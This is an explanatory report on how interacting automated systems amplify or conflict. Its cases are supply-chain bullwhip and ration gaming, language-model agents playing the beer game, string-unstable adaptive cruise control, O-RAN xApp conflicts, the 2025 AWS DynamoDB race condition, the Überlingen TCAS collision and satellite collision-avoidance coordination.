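If a wholesaler and a factory apply the same rule to the orders they receive, the variance at the third stage is at least 1.48³ ≈ 3.24 times that of customer demand. The true figure in this example is 3.75, which is above the minimum because the shop's orders, unlike customer demand, are not independent over time. If the shop shares its sales figures and all three stages use the same average, their lead times add up to 6, and the ratio becomes 1 + 12/10 + 72/100 = 2.92. Sharing removes less than a third of the extra variance because each stage still raises its target stock whenever the common forecast rises.

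### Buyers who expect a shortage

When a supplier cannot fill every order, it often divides its stock among buyers in proportion to their orders. Suppose two shops each need 60 crates and the supplier has 90. If both order 60, each gets 45. If one orders 120 instead, it gets the 60 it needs and the other gets 30. If the second shop then also orders 120, both get 45 again. But the supplier now has orders for 240 crates, twice what the shops need, and may expand production to match.

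In this example each shop could keep raising its order. Lee and colleagues limit this by making the supplier's output uncertain, so a shop that inflates its order may have to take all of it if output turns out to be high. They prove that in equilibrium identical shops still order at least as much as they would with unlimited supply, and strictly more under mild conditions. Since shops inflate orders when demand is high but not when it is low, this *shortage gaming* widens the swings in orders. *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply* quotes a description of the practice from 1924, long before ordering software existed.

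The first hard field evidence came much later, in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which studied a Chinese supermarket company that owned 73 large stores and the distribution centre supplying them. Staff at each store ordered independently and earned bonuses that depended partly on the store's sales and stock-outs. When the centre's stock of a product was in its lowest tenth, the centre filled 36 per cent of orders, compared with 95 per cent at other times. When stock was this low, the chance that a store would order the product on a given day rose from 9.6 to 12.8 per cent.

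The centre filled orders in the sequence it received them, so a store that exaggerated an order would only get stock it did not want. The stores instead ordered early, which Bray and colleagues compare to a bank run. Suppose, in their simplified model, that each store expects to sell ten more units before a product becomes obsolete, and that a missed sale costs three times as much as a leftover unit. If there are enough stores, each keeps one unit on the shelf until the centre has only 13 left per store, and then every store orders 13 at once. Using a fuller model fitted to the company's records, they estimate that such runs raised their measures of the bullwhip effect by 6 to 19 per cent.

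Rule-based software suggested each store's orders, but its ten inputs did not include the centre's stock. Staff could see that stock and changed about a tenth of the suggestions, so people probably caused the runs. An automatic system with access to the stock figures would have the same reason to hoard if its only goal were to keep its own store's shelves full.

### How widespread amplification is

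Not all industries amplify fluctuations in demand. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of goods flowing into US industries with the variance of their sales. It found amplification in wholesale industries, but generally not in retail and not in most manufacturing. Highly seasonal industries tended to smooth their demand, as a toy factory does if it works all year to prepare for Christmas. The formula above leaves out this smoothing because it assumes demand has no seasons.

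These figures cover whole industries, so they could miss amplification in individual firms. One firm's surge in orders may coincide with another's lull, leaving the industry total fairly steady. The figures also do not separate orders placed by people from orders placed by software.

### Language-model agents in the beer game

The *beer game*, a classroom simulation from the 1960s, puts a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory in a line. Each player decides every week how much to order from the next stage up. Deliveries typically take two weeks, only the retailer sees customer demand, and players pay both for stock they hold and for orders they cannot fill. In 1989 the management researcher John Sterman attributed the resulting swings in orders to players who disregarded beer they had ordered but not yet received. Lee and colleagues replied that players who know little about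 demand are right to revise their forecasts, so rational players could also produce swings. Software that keeps track of its orders should largely solve the problem if Sterman was right, but would solve only part of it if Lee and colleagues were.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language-model agents. The researchers ran every agent, and the same model played each role, so the agents did not have separate owners. Customers bought 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on. These are the costs over 30 runs of 25 weeks:

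| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation, % of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26 |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13 |

Without extra training, supply chains run by GPT-5 mini had costs 33 per cent lower than those run by teams of students, and chains run by Qwen had costs 77 per cent lower. But with the same agents and the same customer demand, a run could cost more than twice the average. Long and colleagues call this *agent bullwhip*. They measure how much the order from a given position in the chain in a given week varies across repeated runs. With Qwen, this variance grew both towards the factory and in later weeks.

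Even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week, Qwen's orders varied from run to run. The variation began with the model's inconsistent answers, which are not among Lee's four causes, and the chain amplified it, so orders varied more further from the customer. Taking a majority vote of 10 or even 100 answers for each order did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked a sound ordering policy, and mention that the agents, much like Sterman's players, overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected stock already on its way.

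*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), which also uses language-model agents in the beer game, interprets the bullwhip effect as friction between players who reason to different depths. Such differences may contribute to the effect but aren't necessary for it, because Long's agents produced it while all using the same model.

In joint training, the researchers trained one copy of Qwen on simulated play in all four positions, then ran a separate copy of the trained model in each position using only local information. This cut the average cost by 40 per cent. When they instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

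Long and colleagues attribute the difference partly to system-wide cost information, which separate firms may be unable to obtain. Their results do not quite establish this, because the jointly trained model in the table, like the separately trained models, learned from each position's own costs. The table reports that version because it performed best. Unlike the separately trained models, it was trained on experience from all four positions. Rival firms might find pooling that experience just as hard as sharing their costs.

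The models in this study are much weaker than the best ones now available, so the cost figures are a poor guide to what current agents would achieve. The comparison between joint and separate training is more relevant to shared infrastructure because it suggests that each firm can improve its agent by its own measure and still leave the chain worse off.

### Waves along a line of cars

When a driver on a motorway brakes briefly, the cars behind brake in turn. A line of cars is *string stable* if the disturbance has shrunk by the time it reaches the last car, and string unstable if the disturbance can grow on the way. An unstable line can produce a jam with no visible cause. A car may settle smoothly behind a leader driving at constant speed and still pass on a larger disturbance than it receives, so testing how it settles does not test string stability.

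*Adaptive cruise control* adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They could not see the manufacturers' code, so they fitted a fixed rule to each car's behaviour:

acceleration = k₁(s − η − Tv) + k₂(u − v).

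Here s is the gap to the car ahead, η is the gap when both cars are stationary, v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the car ahead. T is the extra gap, in seconds of driving, that the system tries to keep. k₁ sets how strongly the system responds to errors in the gap, and k₂ sets how strongly it responds to differences in speed. The fitted rule also includes a sensor delay of up to a second. All seven models were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings.

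The researchers then drove seven identical cars behind a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car slowed more than the one ahead of it. The last car slowed by about 25 mph, fell below the system's minimum operating speed and returned control to its driver. The drop in speed grew from 6 to about 25 mph, an average increase of about 23 per cent per car. The fitted model had predicted a smaller drop, so it may understate how unstable the real cars were.

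Delay was probably not the main reason. Suppose there is no delay and the leader's speed rises and falls in a regular wave, with ω equal to 2π divided by the time between peaks. Each car multiplies the square of the wave's height by

(k₁² + k₂²ω²) / [(k₁ − ω²)² + (k₂ + k₁T)²ω²].

This ratio is never above 1 if 2k₂T + k₁T² is at least 2. For the fourteen fitted settings, that sum is between 0.30 and 0.89, so even perfect sensors would not have made these cars string stable. The hauliers could stop their swings by responding less to an imbalance, but if these cars responded less to speed differences, more waves would grow.

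A longer gap helps, but the cars also responded more gently at the longer setting, which removed some of the benefit. In the model used for the platoon test, T rose from 0.8 to 2.1 seconds while k₂ fell by half, so the sum rose only from 0.59 to 0.74.

The formula also explains why an unstable line can damp some disturbances. At that model's shortest setting, waves grow only if their peaks are more than about 23 seconds apart, and quicker waves shrink. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) had earlier tested a 2015 electric car and similarly found that its cruise control was string unstable but that moderately long lines could still damp some disturbances.

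The platoon test used one car model, but ordinary roads carry cars from different manufacturers. In a mixed line, each car multiplies the size of a small wave by its own factor. All fourteen fitted settings enlarge waves that are slow enough, so no mixture of these cars could damp every wave. However, a car with a better controller could offset several others. If three cars each enlarge a wave by 10 per cent and a fourth cuts it by 30 per cent, the wave leaves the group 7 per cent smaller. Gunter and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single autonomous car eliminated stop-and-go waves on a ring track.

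The tests are strong evidence about seven cars from 2018, but not about newer software. Human drivers also amplify waves, and Gunter and colleagues did not compare them with cruise control, so the tests do not show that cruise control makes traffic worse. The researchers say these systems may still do better than people.

### Comparing the remedies

Firms in a supply chain are often advised to share data on customer demand, and this usually helps. In the beer game, showing every agent the current week's demand cut costs by between 7 per cent (Qwen) and 38 per cent (GPT-4o mini, an older model). When Long and colleagues added five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how much it varied, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69 per cent, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current figure alone. A firm therefore has to test which data help its own system. Competition law may also restrict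 what rivals can share.

Firms in a supply chain can go further and let one company do the forecasting and ordering for several stages, as Procter & Gamble did with Walmart. Each stage then no longer bases its forecasts on orders that already reflect another stage's forecasts, but the other firms have to give up control of their stock.

Information about supply is less clearly helpful. Lee and colleagues recommend that manufacturers share production and stock figures so that buyers do not react to imaginary shortages. But the Chinese stores could see exactly how much stock the distribution centre had, and low stock set off their runs. Sharing stock figures can prevent false alarms, but it may also prompt every buyer to hoard during a real shortage.

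Suppliers can address gaming more directly by changing how they allocate scarce stock. General Motors allocated scarce cars by dealers' past sales, which gave a dealer no reason to inflate its current order. Contracts can also limit how much buyers change their forecasts. In one arrangement that Lee and colleagues describe, buyers submit a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. They may change it by up to 30 per cent four weeks later and by up to 15 per cent four weeks after that, and then have to buy what they forecast.

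A firm can smooth its own orders without anyone else's data. In the three-stage example, doubling the forecasting window from 10 to 20 periods cuts the final variance ratio from 3.75 to 1.90. Sharing demand data but keeping the 10-period window cuts it only to 2.92. With the longer window, though, the forecast takes 20 periods instead of 10 to catch up fully with a lasting change in demand.

Steadier orders can also raise costs. Chen and Samroengraja (2004), in *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, compared two ordering policies and found that the one with much steadier orders often cost the chain more. Smoothing orders can require a shop to hold more stock while the factory gets the benefit, so the shop may need a discount or another incentive to do it.

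A spending limit can prevent the most extreme orders. Long and colleagues capped agents' total spending at twice total customer demand, which reduced costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama. They give two figures for Qwen, 3 and 22 per cent, so the size of its benefit is uncertain. The cap was easier to set in a game than it would be in business, where nobody knows total demand in advance and a tight limit could block a justified order.

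Cars can share data over a radio link that tells each car what others in the line are doing, much as companies in a supply chain can share demand data. Gunter and colleagues cite experiments in which connected cars achieved string stability, even with human-driven cars among them, but no car on sale at the time had this kind of link. A manufacturer can also damp waves without any messages by making cars keep a fixed time gap, if the gap is long enough for how strongly the cars respond. Keeping a fixed distance at every speed makes a line unstable.

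With the same response, the car in the platoon test would need a gap of about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.8 to meet the no-delay condition. At 50 mph, the gap would be about 37 metres longer. If the car kept the short gap, k₂ would have to be more than three times as large, and with a sensor delay of nearly a second, such a strong response could itself cause swings. A buyer might reasonably prefer the shorter gap, since most of the benefit of damping goes to the drivers behind.

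## Automated systems giving conflicting commands

Each car in a line controls its own speed, and each haulier at the dock controls its own lorries. They get in each other's way because the road and the dock have limited room. Two programs can also interfere when there is plenty of room, if both control the same part of a system's *state*, meaning the current values of its settings. For example, if one program opens a valve to fill a tank and another closes it to save water, fitting a wider pipe will not resolve the conflict.

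Suppose a depot limits its chargers to 100 kW. One program lowers the limit by 30 kW when the cold store starts up, and another lowers it by 20 kW when the grid company asks for relief. If both happen, the limit should be 50 kW. But if both programs read 100 before either writes, one writes 70 and the other writes 80, and the later write replaces the earlier one. The chargers can then draw 20 or 30 kW too much. This is a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on the uncontrolled order or timing of steps.

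Testing can easily miss race conditions. If two programs each make one change an hour at a random moment, and each change takes 10 milliseconds from reading to writing, their changes will overlap about once in 180,000 hours. The fault would occur about once in 20 years at a single depot, but about once a week across a company with 1,000 depots.

In the depot, the two changes were compatible and only their timing was wrong. But if two programs try to change the same setting to different values, they conflict no matter which one acts first.

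### Programs that tune the same base station

In an *open radio access network*, or O-RAN, a mobile phone company can combine base-station equipment and control programs from different suppliers. Control programs called *xApps* adjust the base stations every 10 milliseconds to one second. The phone company runs all the xApps, but their suppliers may never have tested them together.

*xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) describes three kinds of conflict from the specifications of the O-RAN Alliance, a standards body. In a *direct* conflict, two programs request incompatible values for the same setting. One might raise transmission power to reach phones at the edge of a cell while the other lowers it to reduce interference. In an *indirect* conflict, the programs change different settings that affect the same measure of performance. For example, one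 might change the threshold at which phones switch to a neighbouring cell while the other tilts the antenna, and both changes move the cell's effective boundary. In an *implicit* conflict, the programs change different settings for different goals, and the connection is hard to see. An energy-saving program might switch off radio units that another program needs for customers with heavy traffic.

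*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) criticises the official definitions as unclear, especially on the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) clarifies the difference with a graph in which arrows run from programs to settings and from settings to measures of performance. In a direct conflict, two programs point to one setting. In an indirect conflict, two settings point to one measure. In an implicit conflict, one setting changes another, as when a cell's bandwidth determines how much radio capacity there is to divide. The graph is useful only if somebody knows where the arrows go, which is hard to work out for implicit conflicts.

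Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, measured a direct conflict with real radio transmission. Their test network had one base station, three Samsung phones and two *slices*, which are virtual networks that share the base station's capacity. Both control programs followed fixed rules that the researchers wrote, and each set the slices' capacity every ten seconds. One always gave each slice half. The other gave the priority slice

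½ × (its share of the phones + 1 / number of slices).

With one phone on each slice, this formula also gives 50 per cent, so the programs agreed. When a third phone joined the priority slice, the formula gave ½ × (⅔ + ½), or about 58 per cent, while the first program still set 50 per cent.

The programs then kept overwriting each other. In one run, the download speed of the phone on the ordinary slice swung between about 10 and 24 megabits per second. An eight-point disagreement would change that slice's capacity by only about a sixth, so the repeated switching may itself have caused some of that variation.

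In ten further runs, a central controller checked every command. If both programs addressed the same slice, it rejected the command from the equal-split program. The average standard deviation of download speeds fell by 78 per cent, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second. This is good evidence that the conflict caused the swings, because the set-up was otherwise identical. Average speed rose from 14.2 to 15.1 megabits per second, but this is small compared with the variation between runs. The controller achieved stability by overriding one of the two goals whenever they clashed.

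Programs can conflict even if they share a goal. Cinemre and colleagues simulated four radio units serving 16 users. They trained one program to set transmission power and another to assign blocks of radio capacity, both with the goal of sending as much data as possible. Each program was trained with the resource it did not control divided equally. When the two ran together without coordination, performance fell by 5 per cent with light traffic and slow-moving users, and by 16 per cent with heavy traffic and fast-moving users. The power program sometimes set a level for a block that nobody was using, or gave little power to a user who had just received many blocks.

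The researchers then trained a scheduler to decide which program should be active, depending on traffic and users' speed. Letting it choose between the two trained programs worked better than running both without coordination, but worse than running either alone. The scheduler left a deactivated program's last settings in place, which may explain part of the loss. Results were best when the researchers added two simple programs that divided power or capacity equally, so the scheduler could replace a trained program instead of keeping its old settings. Cinemre and colleagues note that training all the programs together may be infeasible when they come from different suppliers.

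A phone company could also screen programs before installing them. *PACIFISTA* (2024) describes a system that profiles each program's behaviour, estimates how severely it would conflict with others, and identifies which programs can run together. But a large disagreement over a setting may do little harm. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) compares an energy-saving program with one that increases throughput. When a phone was using 2 megabits per second, the two programs chose very different amounts of radio capacity, but the phone's throughput differed much less. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) proposes separating conflicts that keep resolving themselves from those that keep causing damage.

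Giving programs different levels of control does not prevent conflicts either. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) describes a test with five ordinary phones in which one program set each slice's capacity and another requested a minimum for individual users. All three kinds of conflict occurred. If the first program allows a slice 30 blocks and the second requests at least 35 for one user in it, each command is valid by itself, but they cannot both take effect.

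These results come from simulations and small test networks, so they show how the conflicts work but not how often they cause problems in commercial networks. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* notes that installing several programs does not necessarily cause a conflict.

### How an old plan erased a service's addresses

On the night of 19 October 2025, a race condition disabled a database service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the failure in detail. AWS owned every program involved, and none of the steps described depended on a learned model.

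Software finds the DynamoDB database through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produced a plan listing the addresses for each name. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, ran independently in separate zones so that updates would continue if one failed. Each copy took the latest plan and applied it to one name after another.

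Before starting, an Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied. That night, one copy passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. The table shows what followed, with invented plan numbers:

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | Plan in force for the main name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9 | Idle | 9 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying on other names while the Planner issues plans 11 to 30 | Idle | 9 |
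| 3 | Still retrying | Checks plan 30 and writes it to every name | 30 |
| 4 | Writes plan 10 | Starts to clean up plans much older than 30 | 10 |
| 5 | Continues | Deletes plan 10 | None |

Each write was a *transaction*, which either takes effect completely or not at all. This prevented a name from getting a mixture of two plans, but an old plan could still replace a newer one. The freshness check did not stop this because its result was out of date by the time the delayed Enactor reached the main name.

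Deleting the active plan removed every address for the main name at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a newer plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They identified the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

AWS calls the race condition a latent defect, and the DNS system as a whole was certainly faulty, but neither Enactor would have erased the addresses alone. The delayed Enactor put an old plan back into use, which by itself would have left the service with old addresses. The other Enactor's clean-up then deleted that plan. Without the delayed write, it would have deleted only plans that were no longer in use.

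Restoring the addresses did not end the outage. AWS also rents out virtual servers, and a management program keeps a *lease* on each physical machine that hosts them and renews it every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since 11:48. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

At 2:25, the program began to renew leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. This kind of overload can sustain itself after its original cause is gone. AWS had no established recovery procedure for it. At 4:14, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the program's host machines, which cleared the queues. The program had restored all the leases by 5:28.

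New virtual servers could start again, but a backlog delayed the network settings they needed. Another program checked the health of servers behind AWS's load balancers, which distribute incoming requests. It brought new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy servers could fail the check. AWS's automation removed them from DNS, then put them back when the next check succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic response that took whole zones out of service for some load balancers. At 9:36 a.m., engineers disabled that response and the connection errors stopped. AWS gives 2:20 p.m. as the end of the outage, more than 14 hours after it began, but the last of the affected customers' data-warehouse clusters did not become available again until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.

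AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. If these systems had belonged to separate owners, the owners would first have had to agree to disable them.

### Two opposite commands at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system with fixed rules. When two aircraft with TCAS get too close, their computers coordinate to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots then have to carry out the manoeuvres themselves.

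Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, under the control of a Swiss air traffic centre in Zurich. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, reconstructs the last minute. The controller told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Its crew began descending 36 seconds before the collision, just as TCAS issued them an advisory to climb. At the same moment, the Boeing's crew received an advisory to descend and did so. When the Tupolev's copilot pointed out the "climb" advisory, the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend.

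Either command alone could have prevented the collision. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have worked if TCAS had not responded. If the Tupolev had followed TCAS, it would have climbed while the Boeing descended.

TCAS could reverse its advisories if a crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only under strict conditions. At least nine seconds had to pass after the first advisory, at least four seconds had to remain before the predicted collision, and the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The conditions were meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made crews trust the system less. The two aircraft descended together but did not meet all the conditions. TCAS instead advised the Boeing to descend faster, and following that advisory brought the aircraft closer in height.

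The rules were unclear about which command the Tupolev's crew should obey. After the collision, ICAO (2002), the United Nations' civil aviation agency, quoted training objectives from 1997 under which pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller. But the BFU found that other ICAO rules left the choice to the pilot, and that the Tupolev's manual treated controllers' instructions as the more important protection. FlightGlobal reports that Russian procedure put the controller first. Russian officials told DW, the German broadcaster, that crews should consider both commands and decide for themselves.

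ICAO had also seen an earlier case, in which two large Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in January 2001 after a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS and a crew flew against the TCAS advisory. Japan published its report on the near-collision on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision at Überlingen.

### The rule that TCAS comes first

ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes the rule changes that followed. Pilots should follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller says otherwise, and should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, makes an exception if obeying would put the aircraft in danger. Pilots also have to report the manoeuvre, and the controller must then not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports returning to its clearance.

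TCAS has priority over the controller because it coordinates its advisories between the two aircraft, and the controller may not know about them. If both crews follow TCAS, the aircraft move apart. If one crew follows the controller and the other follows TCAS, both aircraft may move in the same direction. Giving controllers priority would work only if they could see and coordinate both manoeuvres in the seconds available.

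Überlingen is hard to classify because people were involved. The accident was partly an ordinary failure, since the controller noticed too late that the aircraft were converging. He was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled a visual warning and the main telephone lines. A German centre saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone. The final conflict, however, was between two commands that could each have kept the aircraft apart. People chose between them, so the accident was not purely a case of automated systems interfering with each other.

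People also make the rule harder to enforce. In the radio experiment, one controller received both programs' commands and could reject one before it took effect. At Überlingen, only the crew received both commands, and they had about half a minute to act. The Zurich radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and the controller missed the Boeing crew's radio report, which came 13 seconds before the collision. The BFU recommended that ICAO develop a way to send TCAS advisories to controllers automatically. Controllers would then learn of an advisory sooner, but each crew would still have to obey it.

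ICAO says that in simulations a newer system, ACAS Xa, reduced the probability of a near collision by about 20 per cent and produced fewer reversals. Even these better advisories would depend on the crew following them when a controller gave a different instruction.

### Locks, version checks, priorities and single owners

A *lock* lets only one program at a time read and change a setting. In the depot, the second program would wait for the first, read 70 and correctly write 50. A lock covering an Enactor's entire run would have prevented the overwrite at AWS, but the slow copy would have held up every update until it finished. Engineers can make locks expire, but a program that stalls past the expiry time may resume and write anyway. Two programs can also block each other forever if each holds a lock the other needs. Locks also don't resolve incompatible goals, so Sultana's two programs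 would have taken turns setting 50 and 58 per cent.

A *version check at the moment of writing* accepts a change only if it is based on the latest state or, for a numbered plan, if it is newer than the plan in force. The check and the write have to be a single step so that no other program can act between them. At AWS, this would have rejected plan 10 once plan 30 was in force, however long the delay. But the check does not stop two programs with up-to-date information from reversing each other's changes. It can also miss a conflict between two settings. Suppose two radio units cover the same street, and each has a program that may switch it off if the other is on. Both programs read at the same time that the other unit is on, and each switches off its own. Each version check covers only the unit being switched off, whose setting has not changed since it was read, so both checks pass and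 the street loses coverage. Preventing this requires checking both units' settings when either program writes.

With a *priority rule*, one program's command always prevails. This stopped the swings in Sultana's experiment, but the lower-priority program may never achieve its goal. The rule also gives no protection if the preferred command is wrong or out of date. Somebody has to notice the conflict before the rule can apply, which is difficult when the programs change different settings. Where people carry out the commands, they all have to know and follow the rule.

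If each setting has a *single owner*, only one program can change it, and the others have to send that program requests. The owner can combine compatible requests, as the depot needed, and no other program can overwrite the result. But if the owner fails, nobody can change the setting. AWS ran three Enactors to avoid this problem. A backup can take over, but if the original was only slow and then resumes, two programs can again change the same setting. Single ownership also does not prevent indirect conflicts. In Cinemre and colleagues' simulation, one program controlled power and the other controlled blocks of capacity, yet running them together cut performance by up to 16 per cent.

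For conflicts that get past these protections, an operator can limit how much automated commands change at once. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks take a zone out of service. Such a limit works without identifying which command is wrong, but it could keep servers in use after they have really failed.

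## Vehicles and robots that must decide who gives way

When two programs try to change the same setting, a priority rule can decide which command takes effect. Two satellites on course to collide need a similar rule to decide which one moves. Only one has to move, and each operator would prefer that the other did. This is an *anti-coordination game*, in which the parties do best by choosing differently.

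Suppose a manoeuvre costs an operator 1 in fuel and lost working time. If neither satellite moves, each operator's expected collision loss, meaning the damage multiplied by its probability, is 10. Each operator then faces these costs:

| | The other moves | The other holds |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 1 | 1 |
| Hold | 0 | 10 |

One satellite moving while the other holds is an equilibrium. The operator that moves would pay 10 instead of 1 if it held, and the operator that holds would pay 1 instead of nothing if it moved. As at the warehouse dock, the reverse arrangement is an equilibrium too. There is also a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each satellite moves with the same probability p. Moving and holding must then cost the same on average, or both operators would always take the cheaper option:

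1 = 10(1 − p), so p = 0.9.

Neither satellite moves in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of encounters, both move in 81 per cent, and exactly one moves in the other 18 per cent. The average cost is 1 each, or 2 for the pair, twice the total if one satellite always moved and the other always held. As with the nine jobs and two servers, self-interest explains little of this waste. If both operators chose p to minimise their combined cost, each would move with probability 0.95 and the combined cost would still be 1.95, so they need a way to take different roles.

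### When both satellites move

Two evasive moves can also cancel out, as when two people in a corridor step to the same side. Suppose two satellites are due to arrive at the same moment at the point where their orbits cross. If one delays its arrival by half a second, the other will be almost four kilometres past that point, since it travels at about 7.5 kilometres a second. But if both delay by half a second, they are back on course to collide.

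In *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance under Communication Constraints*, Kim, Al-Husseini and colleagues (2026) model two satellites with different operators. Each burn shifts the predicted separation in one direction or the other, and the shifts add up, so two equal burns made at the same time can double the shift or cancel it.

Suppose each satellite in the example that moves picks one of two directions at random, so that when both move, their burns cancel half the time. Moving now costs 1 + 5p on average, because the collision loss of 10 remains if the other satellite also moves and the burns cancel. Holding still costs 10(1 − p), so the two costs are equal at p = 0.6. At this value, neither satellite moves in 16 per cent of encounters, and both move but cancel in another 18 per cent. The danger therefore remains in 34 per cent of encounters instead of 1 per cent,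 and the average cost to each operator rises from 1 to 4.

A rule about which way to move would prevent the cancellations, as TCAS does for aircraft when both crews obey it. A rule about who moves would prevent both the cancellations and the unnecessary manoeuvres.

### ESA, OneWeb and Starlink

The numbers in the example are close to those of an encounter in 2019, when the European Space Agency (ESA) moved its Aeolus satellite out of the way of Starlink 44, one of the first 60 satellites in SpaceX's internet constellation (ESA, 2019). ESA contacted SpaceX on 28 August, five days before the predicted encounter, and SpaceX replied within a day that it had no plan to act. ESA normally moves a satellite when the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. By Sunday, 1 September, it was about 1 in 1,000. If a manoeuvre is just worth its cost at ESA's threshold, the expected loss from not moving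 was now about ten times that cost. On Monday morning, half an orbit before the encounter, Aeolus fired its thrusters in a manoeuvre planned to raise it by 350 metres.

ESA credits the early contact with making the maneuver safe, because it knew that the Starlink satellite would stay on its forecast path. But SpaceX had given its answer before the risk rose. SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver* reports that a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept its staff from learning of the increase. That bug was a fault in one company's system, and the two operators interacted through staff emails rather than through automated systems reacting to each other.

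In April 2021, a OneWeb satellite on its way to a higher orbit had to pass through the orbit of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The two companies disagree about what happened. The Verge's *OneWeb, SpaceX satellites dodged a potential collision in orbit* cites a US Space Force alert that put the probability of collision at 1.3 per cent and the closest distance at 190 feet. OneWeb's head of government affairs said that SpaceX had switched off its automatic avoidance system and steered its satellite away manually.

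Goldman (2021), SpaceX's director of satellite policy, gave a different account to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the US. He put the probability of a collision between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. By his account, OneWeb's satellites needed more time to plan a manoeuvre than Starlink's, so OneWeb chose to move without waiting for another warning. It asked SpaceX to switch off the automatic system so that only one satellite would move. The risk given in later warnings was below the usual thresholds, but OneWeb moved its satellite anyway, and the two passed more than a kilometre apart. Goldman was arguing against restrictions that OneWeb wanted on SpaceX, so he had an interest in playing down the danger.

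The Verge quotes Victoria Samson asking what the point of an automatic system is if its owner has to turn it off when a collision threatens. If Goldman's account is right, switching it off gave each satellite a clear role. OneWeb could not have relied on Starlink 1546 to stay put while the automatic system could still move it. The staff therefore prevented a possible interaction between the two operators' systems, but they could not do this for hundreds of encounters a day.

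*Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) describes SpaceX's system as using a fixed rule, under which a satellite moves if the estimated probability of collision reaches a threshold. The Verge, however, called the system AI-powered.

### Agreeing who moves

NASA and SpaceX agreed in advance which spacecraft would give way. Under their *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement*, announced in March 2021, Starlink satellites move and NASA's spacecraft hold their planned course. The stated aim is that the two "do not inadvertently maneuver into one another".

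If a Starlink satellite has a fault and cannot move, NASA may have to move its spacecraft instead. SpaceX therefore has to report such a satellite as soon as practical, and both sides have to share trajectory data. NASA also has to give at least eight hours' notice of an emergency change of course. If either side acts on old information, both spacecraft might move or neither might, despite the agreement.

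SpaceX uses a different arrangement for satellites that pass through Starlink's orbits on their way elsewhere. The passing satellite has the first chance to move, well before the encounter, and SpaceX takes over closer to the time, which SpaceX (2026) calls "time-domain deconfliction". Suppose the passing satellite and Starlink each fail to avoid the danger 10 per cent of the time when it is their turn to act. If the failures are independent, the danger remains in 1 per cent of encounters, as in the original mixed equilibrium, but the satellites make an average of 0.99 successful manoeuvres per encounter, compared with 1.8 manoeuvres in that equilibrium. This reduction depends on Starlink detecting in time whether the first satellite has moved.

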